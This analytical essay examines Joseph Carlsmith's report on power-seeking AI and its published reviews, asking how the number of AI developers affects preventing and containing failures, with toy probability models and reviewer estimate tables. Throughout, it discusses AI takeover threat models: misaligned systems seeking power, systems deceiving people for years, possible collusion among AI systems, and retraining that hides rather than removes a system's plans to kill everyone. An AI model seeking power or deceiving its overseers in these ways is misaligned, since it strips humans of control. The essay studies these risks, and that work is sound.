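High-impact failures could be strong evidence that the world is bad at responding to warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the world is good at responding. If it is, the chance of high-impact failures is 40%, and if it isn't, the chance is 90%. The average is 65%, which matches Carlsmith's estimate. If such failures do happen, the probability that the world is good at responding falls from 50% to 0.20 ÷ 0.65, or about 31%. But a larger disaster might also produce a stronger response. Carlsmith suggests that sufficiently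 frightening failures could lead to worldwide bans that would seem out of the question in calmer times.

How the world reached the trillion-dollar threshold also matters. It might have suffered two hundred incidents that cost $5 billion each, all of which somebody contained. People in that world would be good at containing failures but bad at preventing them. Or a single system might have caused the whole loss before anyone stopped it, even though every other developer had been careful. The high-impact failures premise is true in both cases, but the chance of avoiding disempowerment might be very different.

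### The alignment tax

Cautious actors face a further problem if safe methods need more resources than riskier ones or produce less capable systems. This disadvantage is called an *alignment tax*. In section 6.4, Carlsmith argues that without strong coordination, the tax makes it harder for cautious actors to compete. He counts people who use well-behaved AI systems to defend against misaligned ones among these actors, so the tax can weaken containment as well as make prevention harder.

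Suppose a safe method reduces the useful work a system gets from each computer by 30%. If the defenders and a misaligned system have equal numbers of computers, the defenders do 70 units of work for every 100 the misaligned system does. They would need about 43% more computers to match it. With four times as many computers as the misaligned system, they would do 280 units for every 100 and could probably tolerate the 30% loss.

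But those 280 units help only if the defenders can combine them, so coordination matters even when every actor is careful. If four separate companies each guard their own network, a misaligned system can concentrate its 100 units on one company's 70. This defence follows the traditional sum rule when the companies cooperate, but comes closer to weakest-link when they don't and one break-in is enough to cause serious harm.

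Amodei writes that the AI systems we build are likely to be among our best tools for defending against AI that other people build carelessly. Carlsmith also expects defenders to have AI systems, including specialised ones that do not plan. How much these systems would help depends on the size of the tax, which neither Amodei nor Carlsmith estimates.

### From many actors to "the world"

Near the end of section 6.4, Carlsmith lists the basic causes that an adequate response would probably have to address. They include the difficulty of practical PS-alignment, the strong incentive to deploy risky systems, and lastly "the multiplicity of actors in a position to take such risks".

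He writes that a response will probably have to address "one or more" of these causes, which leaves open that humanity could succeed even if the number of actors stays high. The most hopeful example would be a reliable alignment method with a low alignment tax. One research group could discover it, as in a best-shot task, and every developer could then benefit. They would all still have to adopt it, but if the tax were zero, even a fairly selfish company would have little reason to refuse.

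In chapter 8, Carlsmith briefly explains why he assigns 40% to the disempowerment premise. He thinks that a trillion dollars of damage would not necessarily lead to disempowerment, especially if AI capabilities grow slowly, but that things would look dire by then. He writes that it is possible but far from certain "that the world gets its act together at that point".

He mentions no separate actors in this explanation, although in explaining the previous premise he refers to "a lot of relevant actors", their different levels of caution and the poor prospects for international coordination. He may still have considered them when he chose the 40%, because he introduces the chapter as a summary made with the earlier discussion in mind, and that discussion includes section 6.4. But a reader cannot tell how far the 60% depends on one actor containing the dangerous systems, and how far on nearly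 everyone refraining from deploying more.

Treating the world as one agent can make correction look too easy. A person who has lost a trillion dollars through a mistake has a strong reason not to repeat it. With many actors, the losses may fall mainly on people who had no part in the decision. The next company to deploy may then have little reason to change course, even if it knows what went wrong, because it has lost little and still expects a profit.

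The same shorthand can also make correction look too hard. If the remaining danger came from one system in one data centre, the owner could turn it off without any collective action. But a reader who takes "the world" literally might put the chance of success very low, because the world rarely acts together. Whether the phrase makes an estimate too high or too low therefore depends on which of the two tasks the estimator has in mind.

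### Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and cloning

Carlsmith supports his hope of correction with a few historical examples in which people avoided or limited a technology more than a simple look at their incentives would suggest. He presents these as his impressions, without detailed histories. The cases differed in who had to cooperate and how hard their task was.

Accidents at nuclear power stations contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. American regulators, voters and electricity companies could make this change without help from abroad, and France went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Each country's caution mainly protected its own residents. The example is good evidence that frightening accidents can change a country's policy, but little evidence that countries will act together. A country that gives up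 dangerous AI systems could still be harmed by one deployed elsewhere. Carlsmith also thinks the retreat from nuclear power may have done more harm than good, so a strong response to an accident isn't necessarily wise.

Nuclear weapons are a closer match for prevention. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would have expected more countries to acquire them, and more use of them, than had happened by 2021. Avoiding their use is a weakest-link task because it requires restraint from every country that has them, and no country has used one in war since 1945. The effort to stop their spread has been less successful, since nine countries now have them. It also did not depend entirely on each country restraining itself, because the United States and the Soviet Union both pressured other countries not to build their own.

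Nine countries having nuclear weapons may count as a success by the standards of 1950, but nine developers deploying misaligned APS systems might be a disaster. Countries can keep nuclear weapons for decades without harming anyone because the weapons do their damage when somebody decides to use them, whereas a misaligned system could start seeking power without any such decision. TheComparison is also less reassuring because it isn't enough for AI developers to own dangerous systems and leave them switched off.

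Human cloning is more like AI in that many more actors, including private laboratories, could attempt it. Carlsmith says people have avoided it and some kinds of human genetic engineering mainly on ethical grounds. But few people could get rich or win a war by cloning a human, whereas his argument about AI assumes strong incentives to build APS systems. The restraint on genetic engineering had also failed at least once before he wrote. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. Nearly every other scientist had respected the norm, and it survived because one breach affected only a few people. With APS systems, a single breach might do much more harm before anyone could punish the person responsible.

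In a footnote, Carlsmith adds the example of chemical weapons, which he thinks armies used less in combat in the Second World War than in the First. The countries at war had to hold back, and each could threaten to retaliate if another did not. A similar threat might restrain governments that deploy dangerous AI, provided that others could trace a failure to them. It would be less useful against the AI systems themselves because, as Carlsmith observes, a misaligned system may not have the "return address" that makes mutual deterrence work.

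All these examples concern prevention, and none required people to contain a technology that was actively trying to escape. Carlsmith draws this contrast early on, when he notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. The examples therefore give some support to the hope that people can agree to stop doing something dangerous, but they show very little about whether people could regain control of a system that resisted them.

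### Coordination in 2026

The main coordination efforts of 2026 also aim largely at prevention, and each covers only some of the relevant actors. The voluntary White House accord of September commits its six signatories to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It leaves out Chinese developers, smaller laboratories and the many organisations that use AI systems without building them. The July open letter "Pacing the Frontier" drew signatories from a wider range of companies, including smaller firms such as Thinking Machines (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*). But the signatories were employees asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development, so the letter does not bind their employers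 or any government. They argued that no single company or country can slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Amodei's November proposal would reach further within the United States because it calls for legislation. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the rules as applying to all frontier AI companies, including any that would not volunteer, and reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. American legislation would not by itself bind a developer in China. Amodei had addressed that problem separately in September, when he proposed that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

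## How reviewers read the role of many actors

If a safety agreement covers only some of the relevant actors, its value depends on how much harm the others can do and who can stop them. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about both. Some thought his six premises make it hard to see how much of the danger comes from having many actors. Others expected having many competing powers to help, because rivals could keep a misaligned AI system in check, as states do with one another.

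### The review exercise

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of Carlsmith's draft. He published the first ones, along with some of his responses, on 16 December 2021 in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He added a review by Eli Lifland in October 2022, one by Ben Levinstein in July 2023, and the results of a separate exercise with 21 experienced forecasters in October 2023. Twelve individual reviews are public. An academic economist wrote another but declined to publish it.

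The twelve reviewers are not a representative sample of expert opinion. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a reader asked why so few of them were mainstream machine-learning researchers. Carlsmith replied that Open Philanthropy had approached some people because it expected them to disagree with him in one direction or the other, and others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. The number of reviewers on each side therefore mostly reflects whom Open Philanthropy asked.

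The standard form contained a summary of each chapter, followed by requests for comments and probabilities. Aschenbrenner completed it in August 2021 (*Alignment report reviewer questions*). The form mentioned the number of actors twice, first as a reason people might deploy misaligned systems and then as one of the causes a correction might have to address. Anyone who filled it in had therefore seen the point, but none of the questions was about how many actors the reviewer had in mind.

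The form also included a question on the probability of alignment difficulty after its summary of the deployment chapter, and one on the probability of high-impact failures after its summary of the correction chapter. Reviewers never had to estimate how likely somebody was to deploy a misaligned system.

### Lifland and the safe state

Lifland, a forecaster, objects that the report's premises focus on how a catastrophe might come about, which leads readers to picture a particular AI system, or group of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. He thinks readers should also ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which "no actors will deploy APS-AI systems that disempower humanity". Otherwise, he thinks, it is very hard to account properly for the number of actors.

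He borrows the idea of a *win condition* from strategy board games, where players often aim for a position that makes later success likely, such as a strong set of cards. For AI, the final win condition would be a world with well-aligned APS systems and almost no chance that anyone could create a misaligned one that ruined it. An intermediate one might combine an agreement among the major developers to slow down, simpler AI systems that watch for dangerous ones, and extensive alignment research.

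The shared house shows why this can change an estimate. Suppose each of the five residents uses the garden gate once a day and remembers to shut it 99% of the time. Over a hundred days, they use the gate 500 times, and the chance that they shut it every time is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Someone who asks what would keep the dog in all summer will soon see that careful residents are not enough, which is easy to miss when imagining one resident on one afternoon.

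In principle, asking for the chance of catastrophe and asking for the chance of avoiding it must give consistent answers, since the two add up to 100%. Lifland accepts that Carlsmith's framing is technically sound but argues that it biases people's estimates of catastrophe downwards, partly because they are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If safety requires restraint from every actor, including those who arrive later, a very high probability of failure may be reasonable even though it feels overconfident. One could test for this bias by giving the two questions to different groups of readers.

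Carlsmith replies that estimating the chance of a good future would be too broad, because it would have to cover the misuse of aligned AI, disappointing futures without an obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. But he accepts that it is important to ask whether the world will reach a state where no actor deploys a system that disempowers humanity, and that his report could perhaps stress more that such a state is necessary. Lifland agrees that risks unrelated to AI are outside the report's scope, but says one still has to know which states would be stable enough to prevent even an obvious catastrophe.

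Lifland's safe state rules out deployments that disempower humanity, but it allows for careless actors whose systems other people can contain. A world could reach it by preventing dangerous deployments, by building defences that make them survivable, or by doing both. His example of AI systems that police other AI systems belongs partly to the second approach.

### Which side has to get everything right

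Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, makes a related objection to the structure of the argument. His objection relies on the difference between conjunctive claims, which are true only if all their parts are true, and disjunctive claims, which are true if at least one part is.

A traveller has an independent 80% chance of catching each of a bus, a train and a ferry. If the traveller must catch all three to arrive, arriving is conjunctive, and its probability is 0.8³, or about 51%. If each one goes all the way to the destination and the traveller can try them one after another, catching any one is enough. Arriving is then disjunctive, and its probability is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%.

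In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires all six premises to hold, so humanity escapes if any one fails. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thinks instead that survival requires several things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares adds that these are not his own numbers.

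He shares Carlsmith's worry that a long list of premises lowers the estimate. The number of actors matters here because Carlsmith's list has one premise for high-impact failures, however many developers there are, while an account of survival could have a separate premise for each developer. With ten developers, a reader who won't give any of them more than a 90% chance of avoiding a failure would put the chance that all ten avoid one at no more than 35%, assuming independence. Reluctance to assign high probabilities therefore lowers the estimate of whichever outcome, catastrophe or survival, is split into a list of premises.

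Soares therefore wants people to write out both catastrophe and survival as conjunctions and reconcile the results. A reader who accepts 5% for catastrophe from one list and 22.5% for survival from the other has accounted for only 27.5% of the probability. At least one list must have numbers that are too low or include a condition that isn't necessary.

Carlsmith suspects that the three conditions in this example are not all necessary for survival, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a not very competent research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If the chance of survival were 30% whenever one of the three conditions failed, the overall chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30, or about 46%. He also argues that some claims really are more conjunctive than others, so the skill is in dividing an argument where its real divisions are. The prediction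 that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them deserves a very low probability, and listing its parts does not bias the estimate.

Neither man's list includes the number of actors. The survival example treats "research culture" as a single thing that is either competent or not, although nine laboratories might have a competent culture and a tenth might lack one. Rewriting the argument so that survival requires several conditions to all hold doesn't by itself establish how many developers must behave well.

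### The time before someone else deploys

The clearest part of the objection about many actors concerns time. Soares expects alignment to be too hard to solve between the first team getting a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, though he doesn't expect it to be harder than any technical problem humanity has ever faced. The deployer might be a rival, or it might be the first team itself, acting from incompetence or because it sees no better move.

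The more rivals a leading team has, the less time it tends to have before one of them deploys an unsafe system. Suppose the team needs two years to make its own system safe, and each rival has an independent 20% chance each year of catching up and deploying an unsafe one. With one rival, the chance that the team gets its two years is 0.8², or 64%. With five rivals it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even though the alignment problem is no harder.

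He gives a bleak description of how people would behave in this period. In one example, a team sees its AI system drawing up plans to kill everybody and retrains it until the plans no longer appear, although outsiders warn that this hides the behaviour without removing it. Worried employees have too little influence to stop a project. In another, a government already has a copy of the code and is using it dangerously, so the team decides that deploying its own version carries less risk. He expects the future to resemble the war in *Catch-22*, where everyone fumbles, rather than the one in *Saving Private Ryan*, with its dutiful soldiers.

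Carlsmith finds the case of the government with the stolen code quite imaginable. He thinks a laboratory head who saw an AI system planning to kill everyone would do much more than order some retraining, though he is less sure about subtler signs. He also notes that people are suspicious of strange technologies and can respond to small accidents with intense regulation, which looks like incompetence but could help.

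He also disagrees about the interval. He expects researchers to spend years working with systems that already show the relevant problems, so they could start on alignment before the most dangerous system arrived. He also expects long delays between building a system and using it widely, mostly because of bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology, with general responsibility playing a smaller part. The argument about delays is more convincing for a hospital or an army than for every possible deployer, because if ten organisations face delays of different lengths, the one with the shortest delay deploys first.

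A single actor might solve the problem for everybody through what Soares calls a "pivotal action", which is using an AI system to end the period of acute danger by decisively preventing any other system from destroying the world. In public-goods terms, this would replace a weakest-link task with a best-shot one. It would also give one group enormous power over all the others, at a time when he expects most groups to be fumbling.

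A commenter on his post suggests that if the leading laboratories behaved well but had no such solution, they might realise that their systems were unsafe and halt, and a runner-up that didn't understand the danger might then deploy its own. Another commenter points out that halting is still better than finding excuses to continue. Both can be right, because a halt prevents some dangerous deployments and gains time, though how much time depends on the runner-up.

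### Warnings that never come or do no good

Carlsmith's hope of correction relies partly on people learning from early failures, but Soares doubts they will get the chance. He thinks few AI systems will be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, because capabilities may rise past that range very quickly. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this view, and writes that he has considered revising the disempowerment premise to reflect a closer link between the two outcomes.

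Soares expects that civilisation would waste a warning even if one came. His example is Covid-19, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. He predicts that the world will still fail to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous or more transmissible to study them. He argues that only a handful of academics benefit from that research, whereas very large businesses profit from AI.

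Carlsmith finds this argument fairly compelling but points out that nuclear accidents did provoke strong reactions. He then imagines a far worse AI failure, in which an AI crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before humans stop it by turning off the internet. He can readily imagine this leading to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb one another's largest computing centres. Soares grants that such an event might be enough, but does not expect AI to fail at exactly that level.

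Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has similar doubts. According to the summary table accompanying the reviews, he thinks that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots or goes together with belief in them, and that suitable ones could fail to occur in many ways. He is pessimistic about how well civilisation would respond, and thinks disempowerment is very likely once high-impact failures have happened. In the comments on the *Reviews* post, he says that concern about multi-stage arguments makes him more pessimistic than the product of his six probabilities implies.

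In those comments, Carlsmith and Kokotajlo mainly discuss how soon powerful AI will arrive. They are closer on warning shots than their overall views might suggest, since Carlsmith also doubts that warnings will be enough. He uses a version of the narrow-range argument in his reply to Aschenbrenner, who hopes that a frightening failure would lead to a moratorium. Carlsmith writes that few systems may be able to frighten the whole world into stopping a profitable industry without also being able to take power.

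Someone who is pessimistic about a response may still propose one. Lawfare reports that a later proposal by Kokotajlo and his colleagues calls for the United States and China to be very open with each other about AI research, to prevent a race.

### Rivals that hold one another in check

Aschenbrenner sees the presence of many powerful actors as a source of safety. He describes human society as "depraved agents" (people, groups and nations) that competition keeps in check. His main example is China, which he calls very misaligned and probably power-seeking. It has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, but other countries keep it in check. Amazon is also powerful, and societies direct it mostly towards ends that people want. He expects misaligned AI systems to be kept in check too, because they would appear in a world that already had many other advanced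 systems.

He accepts Carlsmith's estimate for high-impact failures and thinks that damage on the scale of climate change is quite plausible, but he doubts that it would lead to permanent disempowerment. He makes two exceptions. If somebody in a garage could suddenly build an advanced APS system in a world like today's, he writes, "we are doomed". He thinks humanity would also be in trouble if many systems deceived it in the same way for years, until people had handed over control of everything, including the armed forces.

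Carlsmith replies with his comparison to chimpanzees, which gain nothing from rivalry between humans. He also gives an example in which several powerful AI systems each try to get as many clicks as possible for a different website. None can take over because they are evenly matched, but humans and the institutions that serve humanity can no longer compete with any of them. Rivalry protects people only if humans and the tools they control are still serious competitors.

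The comparison with China is weaker because the countries that counter China are also run by people, who need food, clean air and a functioning society. Humans end up with the power whichever side gains from the rivalry, but competition among misaligned AI systems doesn't guarantee that. The comparison works much better for a world in which many capable systems do what their human users want and only a few do not.

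Aschenbrenner thinks it would be easy to set one system against another, for instance by telling an American military AI to fight a Chinese one. Carlsmith doubts this if both systems are misaligned. The American operators would have to make sure their system never found it worthwhile to seize power, which is nearly the same task as making it practically PS-aligned. They would also want it to win, which would be a reason to give it more computers and independence.

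Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith disagree most directly about whether many systems would fail together. Aschenbrenner finds it implausible that many different systems, built by different countries, would all be misaligned and would collaborate to deceive people from the start. Carlsmith separates three possibilities that this objection combines. He finds it very plausible that many systems could be misaligned for the same reason, which is that nobody has learned how to align them. Many of them might then deceive people, each for its own purposes, without coordinating. They might also actively collaborate, but he doesn't assume this.

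Years after his review, in Rodriguez's podcast interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AI systems. Almost everything would then depend on the values of about ten minds. Such a world could have millions of AI defenders, but very few of them would be independent of one another.

Carlsmith concedes that if take-off is slow and power is spread widely, he expects complicated bargaining between humans and misaligned systems rather than a single AI bloc united against people, and he finds this somewhat comforting. It would also help if one system truthfully exposed another's deception, and he thinks people should try to reward that. But he expects all such measures to be temporary unless somebody also solves alignment in a way that keeps up with growing capabilities.

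### Computing power and help from other AI

Control of computing power is another of Aschenbrenner's reasons for optimism. AI systems need large numbers of chips, which are physical objects that governments can find. If a system began to cause havoc, the US Navy could stop further shipments and missiles could destroy its data centres. He argues that a system would need a large share of the world's computing power to take over, and that people would have no reason to let it have that much.

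Carlsmith agrees that it would help if the most dangerous systems depended on large amounts of computing power. But training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a trained system could be dangerous with only a small share of the total. It might also buy computers, persuade people to give it access to them, or find ways to use them more efficiently.

His other objections are about who would decide to interfere. The dangerous work might be happening inside a government or a respectable company. People who could stop it might be unsure that it was happening, or unconvinced that they needed to act. The political or military consequences of acting might be too severe, and there might be too many projects to deal with. A missile could destroy a data centre in any of these cases, but somebody would first have to decide to launch it, perhaps against an ally or a powerful domestic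 company.

Aschenbrenner also expects defenders to get plenty of help from language models and specialised programs, such as AI for cyber-defence. Carlsmith isn't sure that such tools could counter systems that can plan and understand how power would help them. His doubt depends on an assumption he thinks people should question, that planning and strategic awareness give a real advantage in areas such as science, strategy and persuasion. If they don't, defenders with simpler tools can keep up, and people have less reason to build APS systems. That would make both the incentives premise and the disempowerment premise less likely.

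AI could also help solve alignment itself. Aschenbrenner imagines that a frightening but contained failure leads to a global moratorium on APS systems, during which researchers find a solution with the help of safer AI. Carlsmith calls such help one of the key ways things could turn out well, but the moratorium seems to him to require a very large amount of coordination.

Aschenbrenner thinks people would respond to the risk from power-seeking AI because societies are, in his view, already far too cautious about new technology. During the pandemic, American regulators halted the use of one vaccine over extremely rare side effects. In 2020, no country ran trials that deliberately infected volunteers, although such trials might have made a vaccine available six months sooner and the first country to act would have had a large competitive advantage.

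Soares uses the same pandemic to show that people don't learn from warnings, and the two examples are compatible. Companies needed permission to sell a vaccine, so regulators could be cautious just by withholding it. Scientists were already doing gain-of-function research, so stopping it would have required action against them in every country where they worked. Whether AI resembles the vaccine or the virus research may depend on whether developers need permission to deploy. Not every country was cautious about vaccines, either. Russia approved Sputnik V in August 2020, before completing large-scale trials, and this kind of difference between actors worries Carlsmith.

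### The balance between aligned and misaligned systems

Levinstein, a philosopher, wants more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems. The summary of his review also lists the advantages humans might have besides intelligence, the fact that humans are not especially power-seeking, and the possibility that people will give AI systems power voluntarily.

Carlsmith's response to Aschenbrenner covers much of the first point. He distinguishes two ways humans might remain competitive. They might build aligned APS systems that can compete with the misaligned ones, which would be excellent if possible. Or they might fail to build aligned systems but compensate with other strengths, such as simpler AI tools, control of computing power, existing weapons, and misaligned systems they manage to use well. He thinks the second approach would probably work only temporarily,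 if at all.

An invented example shows what he means by temporary. If the defenders begin with 60 units of capability and grow by 50% a year, while the misaligned systems begin with 40 and grow by 80%, the defenders are still slightly ahead after two years, by about 135 to 130. After three years they are behind, by about 203 to 233. If the growth rates were swapped, the defenders would pull steadily ahead. The number of powers on each side, or even their strength at one moment, is therefore poor evidence about how a contest will end.

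People can give power to AI systems voluntarily without humanity as a whole having chosen the result. For example, one company may willingly hand its management to an AI system, and its competitors may then do the same to survive, although most of the public would have preferred that none of them did.

Carlsmith discusses a similar case with Ben Garfinkel in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Garfinkel, 2021). The example is a future economy of computer emulations of human minds. Carlsmith says it would be an edge case for his definition of disempowerment if the emulations took over through a long series of trades that everyone agreed to, but most humans would not have wanted the outcome on reflection. He adds that such cases could matter in practice.

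Garfinkel also asks whether disempowerment could happen piecemeal, with one group of systems taking a little control from humans one year and another group taking a little more the next. In a reply more specific than any of his premises, Carlsmith puts most weight on two kinds of scenario. In one, some subset of AI systems gains a decisive advantage and takes nearly all the power. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways over a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years, through separate incentives and coordination failures. He would be more hopeful about people noticing a slower process and working together to stop it.

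Carlsmith doesn't say how his 40% for the disempowerment premise divides between the two cases. Levinstein's question about balance applies mainly to the second case, because in the first there is no longer a balance.

### Whether the two camps contradict each other

Lifland thinks that having many actors makes a dangerous deployment more likely, while Aschenbrenner thinks that having many powers makes it easier to stop one. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about the chance that a failure happens and the second is about the chance that it spreads. Both could be right, since a new AI developer may add to the danger and the defences at the same time.

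A simple model combines the two effects. Let each of *N* actors have a probability *p* of causing a failure, and let each of them, acting as a defender, have a probability *s* of stopping any given failure. If everything is independent, the chance that at least one failure gets past every defender is:

1 − [1 − *p* × (1 − *s*)ᴺ]ᴺ

The outer *N* counts chances for something to go wrong, and the inner *N* counts chances to stop it. The table sets *p* to 10% and *s* to 20%. In the last column, the defenders all have the same strengths and weaknesses, so either all of them stop a given failure or none do.

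| Number of actors | At least one failure | At least one spreads, independent defenders | At least one spreads, identical defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% | 15% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 57% |
| 20 | 88% | 2% | 81% |

With independent defenders, the danger rises with the number of actors at first, then falls once the extra protection outweighs the extra failures, but with identical defenders it only rises. Whether a larger field is safer therefore depends heavily on how similar the defenders are. Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner argue about this when they discuss whether AI systems will fail together. The model's assumption that all defenders try to stop every failure is optimistic, while its assumption that every failure they don't stop is a disaster is pessimistic.

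Some disagreements remain, because Soares and Kokotajlo also make claims about what happens after a failure. Soares thinks that an AI system with enough understanding could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. Twenty defenders would be little better than one against such a weapon. Aschenbrenner accepts that a sudden jump to a vastly superior system would be fatal, so he and Soares disagree mainly about how likely such a jump is. Carlsmith thinks this is probably a source of disagreement, and asks Soares how much more hopeful he would be if progress were slower or a decisive advantage harder to get.

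The reviewers also disagree about human competence. Aschenbrenner expects people to take extraordinary measures against a dangerous system, and cites the defeat of the Nazis as an example of how "we got our act together". He argues that any AI system people failed to stop would probably be only slightly misaligned, because they would have tried much harder to stop a worse one. Carlsmith replies that in most cases of disempowerment, people would badly want to stop it but be unable to. Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that humanity can act on what most people want, whereas Soares expects neither warnings nor good intentions to produce a joint response.

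### Reviewers who left the matter aside

Garfinkel does not object to what Carlsmith says about many actors, and he restates the point about independent decisions in his summary. He largely agrees with the deployment chapter, and says the reasons people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views more than anything else in the report. His main doubts are about whether AI systems would seek power in the first place.

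The first anonymous reviewer mentions the number of actors only when objecting to the comparison with climate change. The summary of main objections in the *Reviews* post includes no argument about the number of actors from Neel Nanda, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad, David Wallace or the second anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist. Nanda comes closest, asking for more attention to biases in deployment decisions and for a separate treatment of warning shots, but both requests would make sense even if there were only one developer.

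The summary doesn't show whether these five agreed with Carlsmith about many actors, disagreed, or hadn't thought about it. It also leaves out Garfinkel's restatement and his question about piecemeal disempowerment, so a reviewer may have discussed a point that the summary omits. The five reviewers' probabilities for the premises don't show what they thought about many actors either, because a reviewer could reach the same probability by imagining one actor or fifty.

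## What the reviewers' and forecasters' estimates show

Ten of the twelve public reviewers gave a single figure for each of two premises, high-impact failures and disempowerment. Their answers range from 10% to 95% for high-impact failures and from 0.5% to 95% for disempowerment. The reasons they gave mostly don't support the idea that the spread comes from imagining different numbers of actors, although the figures fit that explanation surprisingly well.

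### The reviewers' figures

The estimates below come from the summary table in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The last column is the product of each person's two estimates, which is the chance that failures and disempowerment both occur if the first three premises are true. Neither Carlsmith nor the reviewers published these products or the medians, which are calculated here from the published figures.

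| Reviewer | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Median of the ten | 64% | 57% | 30% |
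| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% |

Carlsmith's estimate is almost exactly the reviewers' median for high-impact failures but 17 percentage points below it for disempowerment. Ten hand-picked reviewers don't represent experts in general.

Soares doesn't fit the table because he merged the last three premises into one. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gives the resulting three premises about 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and adds that these numbers seem a bit too low to him. Carlsmith's figure for the merged premise is 20%. If Soares's 95% covers failures, disempowerment and catastrophe together, he can't put any of the three below 95%, but the figure doesn't show how he would divide the remaining 5% among them.

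The second anonymous reviewer gave only limits, putting high-impact failures above 80% and disempowerment far below 1%. This reviewer gave no estimate for alignment difficulty, although both answers are supposed to depend on it. Including Soares and this reviewer would raise the median for high-impact failures to about 73% and leave the median for disempowerment at 57%.

The estimates reveal little about how reviewers weigh the number of actors, as Lifland's and Wallace's reviews show. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2022), Lifland objects that Carlsmith's framing gives too little weight to the number of actors. According to the summary table, Wallace's main objections concern timelines and how developers will give AI systems goals. Yet their estimates differ by only five percentage points on each premise, and the products of those estimates differ by one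 point.

### Three contrasting pairs

The first anonymous reviewer and Aschenbrenner give similar chances of disempowerment if the first three premises are true, 9% and 13%, but they disagree about what will prevent it. The anonymous reviewer expects people to avoid high-impact failures but gives them little chance of recovering from one. Aschenbrenner thinks such failures are more likely than not but expects people to contain them. Kokotajlo is pessimistic about both avoiding failures and containing them.

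The simple model of failures and defenders from the discussion of the reviewers' arguments can roughly reproduce all three pairs. In every row below, each actor has a 10% chance of causing a failure and a 20% chance of stopping one. Only the number of actors and the similarity of their defences change.

| Reviewer | Estimates for the two premises | Assumption in the model | Chance of a failure, then of one spreading |
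|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 1 | 10%, then 90% | One actor | 10%, then 80% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65%, then 20% | Ten actors with independent defences | 65%, then 16% |
| Kokotajlo | 90%, then 95% | Twenty actors with identical defences | 88%, then 92% |

The reasons the three reviewers gave do not support what their numbers alone might suggest, that they agree about how dangerous each actor is and disagree about how many actors there will be.

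The first anonymous reviewer mentions the number of actors only when objecting to the comparison with climate change. A small field might make cooperation easier and so help explain the 10%, but the reason in the summary table is optimism that warning shots and feedback would prevent high-impact failures. That optimism could also explain the 90%, since a trillion dollars of damage would then suggest that people had stopped learning from small failures. The same reasoning would apply whether one laboratory learned from its own mistakes or fifty learned from each other's.

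The number of actors matters most clearly to Aschenbrenner, who expects competing powers to keep a misaligned system in check. He accepts Carlsmith's 65% because, he says, a single reckless group such as committed terrorists could already do a lot of damage without powerful AI. But his 20% for disempowerment depends on several other things.

One is the speed of take-off. Suppose he gave a combined probability of 15% to his two exceptions, a sudden jump in capability and long-running deception by many systems. Suppose also that he regarded disempowerment as certain in either case and 6% likely otherwise. The total would be 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.06, or about 20%. With this invented split, three quarters of his estimate would come from the two exceptions, and his confidence in rival powers would explain only why the chance was as low as 6% otherwise.

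Aschenbrenner also expects APS systems to come considerably later than other very capable AI, so people would already have powerful tools and years of experience when the dangerous systems appeared. He calls this an important part of his optimism. The delay would help whether there were one careful developer or many competing ones.

In his reply, Carlsmith thinks one system or group could plausibly come to dominate even if take-off lacked the sudden jump that Aschenbrenner has in mind, because whoever had a realistic lead might be able to turn it into a decisive advantage. Many actors could then be involved when the failures began, with only one dominant by the time people tried to correct them.

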